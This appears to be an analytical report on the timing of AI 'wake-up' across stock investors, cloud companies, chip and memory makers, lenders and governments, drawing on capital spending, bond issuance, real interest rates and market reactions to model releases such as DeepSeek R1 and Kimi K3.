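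Exponential View compared AI sales with depreciation, the loss in value of data centres and chips. In the first quarter of 2026, sales of $25 billion exceeded depreciation, which the firm estimated at $21 billion, for the second quarter in a row. This is less encouraging than it looks, because depreciation lags behind investment that is growing this fast. If the equipment bought in 2026 lasts six years, as Google assumes for its servers, $730 billion of spending will add about $30 billion to each quarter's depreciation, and AI sales would have to double to keep up.

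Cash is already getting tight. Epoch AI found that the five companies' operating cash flow was growing by 23% a year and their capital spending by 70%, and that at those rates spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Fitzgerald. Over the previous twelve months, the four largest spenders together had $62 billion left, down from $209 billion a year earlier. They can keep spending by borrowing or issuing shares, but further growth increasingly depends on what lenders and shareholders believe.

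Analysts don't expect the growth to last. The forecasts Vanguard collected show cloud companies' spending rising to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been too low. Companies began 2026 planning to spend about $640 billion and raised that by at least $80 billion within the year. If the analysts are right this time, spending will have moved from one level to another about seven times higher, with a few years of very fast growth in between. In the FTM, growth would continue after wake-up until world spending on computation reached its ceiling of about $10 trillion a year.

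## Have investors, cloud companies and governments recognised AI at different times?

Stock investors began to reprice companies for AI within two weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Microsoft announced higher AI spending the following April, and the other large cloud companies accelerated their spending over the next two years. TSMC invested less in 2023 and 2024 than it had in 2022. Recognition has therefore been staggered, with two to three years between the first and last actors, although each date depends on which sign of recognition we choose.

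Wake-up means a change in behaviour, so a sign of recognition should be something an actor does with money. It should also be too large for ordinary growth to explain.

| Actor | Sign of recognition | Why this sign | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock investors | Shares in companies exposed to AI outperform others | Prices react within days | December 2022 |
| Private investors | Microsoft's stake of about $10 billion in OpenAI | The money goes directly to a developer | January 2023 |
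| Cloud companies | Capital spending grows by more than half in a year | Few large companies ever grow so fast | Mid-2023 to 2025 |
| Memory makers | SK Hynix approves a factory for AI memory | A factory ties up money for years | April 2024 |
| Chip makers | TSMC's capital spending passes its 2022 level | It covers whole factories | 2025 |
| European Union | €20 billion fund for AI data centres | It commits money as well as attention | February 2025 |
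| Lenders | Large cloud companies issue $108 billion of bonds | Bonds are their main way to borrow | 2025 |

A late date can mean that an actor doubted AI. It can also mean that nobody had yet asked the actor for money.

### Stock investors reacted within days

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. A portfolio that held the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT came out. The effect was stronger for companies with more data of their own. So investors were judging what AI could do for the companies using it before Nvidia's sales rose sharply.

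When someone buys an existing share, the money goes to the previous owner rather than the company, but private investors fund developers directly. After Microsoft's investment, investors' valuation of OpenAI rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to $157 billion in October 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025. OpenAI's revenue was also growing quickly. A tenfold rise over several funding rounds looks more like a gradual response than a switch.

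Public news can take time to reach everyone. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), machine-learning specialists noticed immediately, but public attention peaked a week later, after DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. Around the same time, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value.

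Investors were reacting to R1's cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that training the underlying model cost an estimated $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, compared with about $79 million for GPT-4. If good models needed so little computation, cloud companies might buy fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between 24 and 27 January, but companies that would use computing power rather than sell it did better. Amazon's and Meta's shares rose slightly, and *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure.

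Investors reacted faster in July 2026, when another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Taboga describes the reaction as almost immediate. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% in both episodes, but two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (35%) and MiniMax (17%), had the heaviest losses in July. Kimi K3 was a strong model at an ordinary price, so it threatened competitors more than it threatened chip sales. Other news, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, may have affected prices on the same days. If investors have learned to watch model releases, their reactions to future news should be closer together in time than they were in January 2025.

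### Cloud companies moved within about 18 months of each other

The earliest firm date for a cloud company recognising AI is 25 April 2023, when Microsoft said on its earnings call that it expected a material increase in AI-related capital spending (MarketBeat, *Microsoft Q3 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). Its service for renting OpenAI's models was tiny beside the company's quarterly revenue of $52.9 billion, but the number of customers had grown tenfold in three months, to 2,500.

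Company accounts allow a comparison of all five firms. The growth rates below come from annual figures that Wachter and Wachter collected.

| Growth in capital spending | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First year above 50% since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (year to June) | 17% | 57% | 48% | July 2023 to June 2024 |
| Amazon | −17% | 57% | 59% | 2024 |
| Alphabet | 3% | 66% | 72% | 2024 |
| Oracle (year to May) | 80% | −22% | 200% | June 2024 to May 2025 |
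| Meta | −10% | 39% | 85% | 2025 |

Oracle's 80% rise doesn't count because half of that financial year came before ChatGPT, and spending fell again the next year.

Microsoft moved 18 months before Meta, measured from the middle of each company's first year of fast spending growth. Lowering the threshold to 30% growth moves Meta's date to 2024 and makes Oracle the last, 11 months after Microsoft. These dates show when the companies spent the money, but they decided to spend it earlier, as Microsoft's April 2023 forecast illustrates.

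The five companies' dates, weighted equally, have a standard deviation of six months. With the growth rates used earlier for staggered buyers, total spending ends up only about 3% higher than if all five had switched at the average date, so a modeller can safely give the large cloud companies a single date.

Microsoft may have moved first because it had a stake in OpenAI and could see demand for OpenAI's models before its rivals could. Technical knowledge alone would not explain the order, because Google invented the transformer but moved later. A year after the forecast, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that near-term demand for AI was slightly above the company's capacity, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. By then, extra spending was at least partly a response to customers who were already waiting.

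### Chip and memory makers waited longer

TSMC's annual accounts show capital spending of $36 billion in 2022, about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, and $41 billion in 2025. Its capital spending fell while Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew more than sevenfold. Demand for phone and computer chips was weak, so TSMC could make more AI chips in factories it already had.

One part of the business responded earlier than the total shows. In July 2023, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that the company would roughly double its advanced packaging capacity, although he expected packaging to remain in short supply until about the end of 2024. Packaging lines cost less than chip factories and take less time to build. TSMC thus responded to the immediate bottleneck within months of the surge in orders, but put off the larger commitment for almost two years.

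Memory makers entered the boom after a slump. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of the fast memory in Nvidia's chips, planned to cut its 2023 investment by more than half because memory prices had collapsed. In April 2024 it approved a new factory in South Korea, which it expected to cost more than 20 trillion won (about $15 billion).

Chip makers have good reason to be cautious, since a factory that opens after a boom can lose money for years. In January 2026, when TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in the coming year, Wei told analysts that he was nervous about the sum and had checked demand with the cloud companies as well as with his direct customers. TSMC checked with the cloud companies because chip designers can order more chips than data-centre owners will eventually need.

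The delay has lasting effects because the factories TSMC began paying for in 2025 will open between 2027 and 2030. In the supply-chain example, construction depended on whichever necessary input arrived last, which may well now be wafers. A model that assumes chip makers recognised AI at the same time as cloud companies would predict the arrival of those wafers one or two years too early.

### Lenders became important when cash ran short

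Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and their peers issued $108 billion of bonds in 2025 and almost $220 billion by mid-August 2026, according to *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). The Bank of England expects AI-related bonds from the largest cloud companies to exceed $305 billion for 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (Dow Jones, 2026).

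Those bonds equal about 39% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, up from 26% in 2025. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same companies, and some bonds replace old debt, but the ratio has clearly risen.

The timing of the borrowing reflects cloud companies' need for money more than lenders' beliefs about AI. In 2023, large cloud companies could pay for their data centres out of profits, so they had little reason to borrow, however keen lenders were. The extra interest lenders charge cloud companies compared with governments would be a better sign of lenders' beliefs. If that margin widened while the volume of bonds doubled, lenders would be financing AI without being convinced by it.

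Bonds are only part of what these companies owe or have promised to pay. The Bank of England added leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans to their existing debt and got a total of slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of that would fall due only if particular projects went ahead or failed.

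In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called AI financing increasingly "complex, circular and opaque". Circular financing makes it harder to tell when recognition happened. If a chip maker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chip maker's products, one decision appears in the data as recognition by an investor, recognition by a developer and a rise in chip demand.

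### Governments paid attention before they paid

In October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the American government acted on the strategic value of AI chips by restricting exports to China of the most advanced ones and of the equipment for making them. Judged by policy, governments were among the first to recognise AI, but export controls don't add to AI investment and may reduce it.

Public money is harder to date because much of it supports chips in general.

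| Government | Commitment | What it pays for | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $52.7 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act | Chip factories and research of all kinds | August 2022 |
| Abu Dhabi | MGX, a state-backed investment company | Stakes in AI developers and data centres | March 2024 |
| China | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for a third national chip fund | The domestic chip industry | May 2024 |
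| European Union | €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" | About a third of the cost of each site | February 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned AI company | Data centres and AI models | May 2025 |

The American and Chinese programmes would probably exist without generative AI. Shortages during the pandemic helped motivate the American law, and China had been subsidising chips through earlier funds since 2014. The clearest public commitments to AI computing therefore came from Europe and the Gulf, more than a year after ChatGPT. President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025, but the money was to come from companies and investors, including MGX.

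Europe's plan is small by industry standards. The research organisation interface describes five gigafactories, each with the computing power of at least 100,000 H100 chips. Together they would have half a million H100 equivalents, or 0.5% of the world total that Dean expects for the end of 2027. If the fund covers a third of the cost, the five sites will cost about €60 billion, roughly what Google invests in four months.

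Companies have expanded their AI computing capacity much faster than governments. Epoch AI found that the public sector's share of this capacity fell from 60% in 2019 to 20% in 2025. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. If those rates continued for another year, the public share would fall to about 14%. Such a count would miss secret military systems, so the true public share may be higher.

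Official concern about AI grew in the autumn of 2026 without a matching increase in funding. AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Trump announced a task force on 4 October (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026), and six companies later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). These measures concern how companies manage risk. In Davidson's model, this kind of attention would count as wake-up only if it led to faster spending, and regulation could just as easily slow spending.

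### Does the bond market expect transformative AI?

Bond investors might reveal what the wider market believes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if investors expected AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason too. With fewer savings on offer, borrowers have to pay more. In a simple form,

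*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is expected growth in consumption. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, a rise in certain growth from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate.

Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the 30-year real interest rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, the highest in at least 20 years but still within its historical range. In their original essay, Chow and colleagues wrote that rates could be low either because transformative AI is decades away or because markets badly underestimate how soon it will come. The second explanation is close to Davidson's idea of a world that has yet to wake up.

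Low interest rates are strong evidence against investors confidently expecting an AI boom, but only weak evidence against their giving it a modest probability. Suppose the boom would bring 15 years of 30% growth after 15 years of 2% growth. At the end of those 30 years, an extra dollar would be worth only about 1.5% as much to investors as it would be without the boom. A 10% chance of the boom therefore cuts the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which adds only a third of a percentage point to the annual yield because the loss is spread over 30 years.

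| Chance investors give to the boom | Rise in the 30-year real yield, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 100% | 14 |

A 10% chance of extinction also cuts the price by a tenth, because nobody would be alive to collect the money. Ordinary movements in yields can easily hide a change of that size.

Real yields have since risen further. Robertson reports that the 30-year real yield was around 3% in August 2026, close to an 18-year high. Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, reports a ten-year real yield of 2.95% in early December. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that real yields account for most of the rise in ten-year rates since late February. Phillips (2026), in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive*, reported the same pattern for shorter bonds: the five-year yield rose 0.72 percentage points in the month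 to 25 September, and real yields accounted for 0.66 of that.

In the simple calculation, the quarter-point increase between March and August could mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of a boom from zero to about 7%. But Robertson lists several other causes, including large government deficits, expected increases in central-bank rates and the end of bond purchases by central banks. Cloud companies' borrowing is another. The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in 2024 that an AI boom would raise real rates because it would need so much capital, and the Bank of England now thinks that AI investment may be raising them. Yields can therefore rise because cloud companies have recognised AI, even if the people buying their bonds expect nothing unusual.

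### Why the link between growth and interest rates might fail

AI's effect on interest rates depends heavily on who expects to benefit from it. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to near zero. This can happen if, for example, AI enriches shareholders while everyone else fears losing income and buys safe bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that richer households will control more of the future AI workforce. In that model, competition for control could raise one-year rates to between 10% and 16% before the technology arrives.

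Uncertainty also weakens the link between expected growth and interest rates. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point because people save more when the future is risky. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers several different things, so it can't have one dependable effect on rates.

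Event studies of bond yields fit poorly with the simple theory. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) examined American government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. Under the equation above with *γ* = 2, the average response to a release implies that expected consumption growth fell by 0.049 percentage points a year, or that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations that don't require lower growth, such as AI improving the government's finances and so making its bonds safer.

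The result depends on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the 24 closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the 23 open ones, so the combined effect was roughly zero. It is unclear why similar technology would have opposite effects on expected growth. Investors might expect the gains from open models to spread more widely, or the release dates might coincide with other news.

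Bond yields are therefore a poor guide to wake-up in Davidson's sense. Judging by yields, most investors probably don't firmly expect explosive growth within 20 years, but cloud companies can justify their budgets without expecting it either. Halperin thinks that AI companies could keep growing fast and earn a great deal in an ordinary boom like the one in the late 1990s. A cloud company could recognise enough value in AI to double its data-centre budget and still expect national growth of 3%.

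### When investors drew back

Investors have lost confidence in AI several times since 2022, usually briefly. Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium* reported that chip shares rallied the day after the DeepSeek sell-off. According to Taboga, demand for AI chips did not decline in the following 18 months. Cheaper AI seems to have led people to use more of it.

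In February 2026, share prices may have fallen for nearly the opposite reason. The research firm Citrini published an imagined account of 2028 in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. David Beckworth recalled in the interview with Halperin that the essay spread widely and the stock market dropped at about the same time, though the connection is uncertain. If the essay caused the fall, investors sold because they took AI's abilities more seriously. A drop in share prices is therefore not clear evidence that investors recognise AI less.

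The July 2026 fall after Kimi K3 was part of a wider repricing of chip companies. In November, the Bank of England reported that investors' expectations about AI earnings had swung repeatedly. Reuters noted that shares still looked "stretched" on some measures despite recent falls (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026).

None of these episodes coincided with a fall in yearly capital spending. All five cloud companies invested more in 2025 than in 2024, and all planned a further increase in 2026. They could ignore their share prices as long as profits covered most of this spending, but this becomes harder as they borrow more.

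Spending could also fall without anyone changing their mind about AI. In a note that Robertson quotes, Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, predicted that real yields would keep rising until they curbed the borrowing that was pushing them up. Cloud companies' bond sales may already hint at this. They issued about $29 billion a month up to mid-August, and a total of $305 billion for 2026 would leave only $19 billion a month for the rest of the year. But the figures for sales to mid-August and for the full year come from different sources, and the Bank of England expects a higher total.

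### Independent thresholds, copying or shared news?

Shared news explains the start of the sequence best. The stock market responded to ChatGPT within two weeks. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares with high exposure to AI outperformed those with low exposure in the days around 29 major model releases. Investors in many companies were reacting to the same events.

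Other actors took years to respond even though they had all heard of ChatGPT by early 2023, so news can't explain the delay. The order mostly follows how hard each commitment is to reverse. An investor can sell a share in seconds. A cloud company can slow its server purchases within a few quarters, but a chip factory takes years to build and has few other uses. TSMC followed the same pattern within its own business, deciding to expand packaging in 2023 and raising total investment in 2025. The option value of waiting would predict this pattern even if every actor held the same beliefs about AI. Each actor had its own threshold for committing, which was higher where a mistake would cost more.

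Lenders and governments don't fit that explanation. Bonds are easy to sell, but bond finance arrived late because cloud companies hadn't needed it earlier. Public budgets depend on legislation and on whether officials think companies will do the work without public money. A modeller who used the date of bond finance or public spending to measure belief would put recognition too late.

Copying is most plausible among the cloud companies, which compete for the same customers. They accelerated within 18 months of each other, and all kept expanding after DeepSeek gave them a public reason to pause. A company would behave this way if it feared losing customers to its rivals, but also if it had more orders than it could fill. Microsoft was already in that second position in April 2024, and the same surge in demand would have reached its rivals at about the same time.
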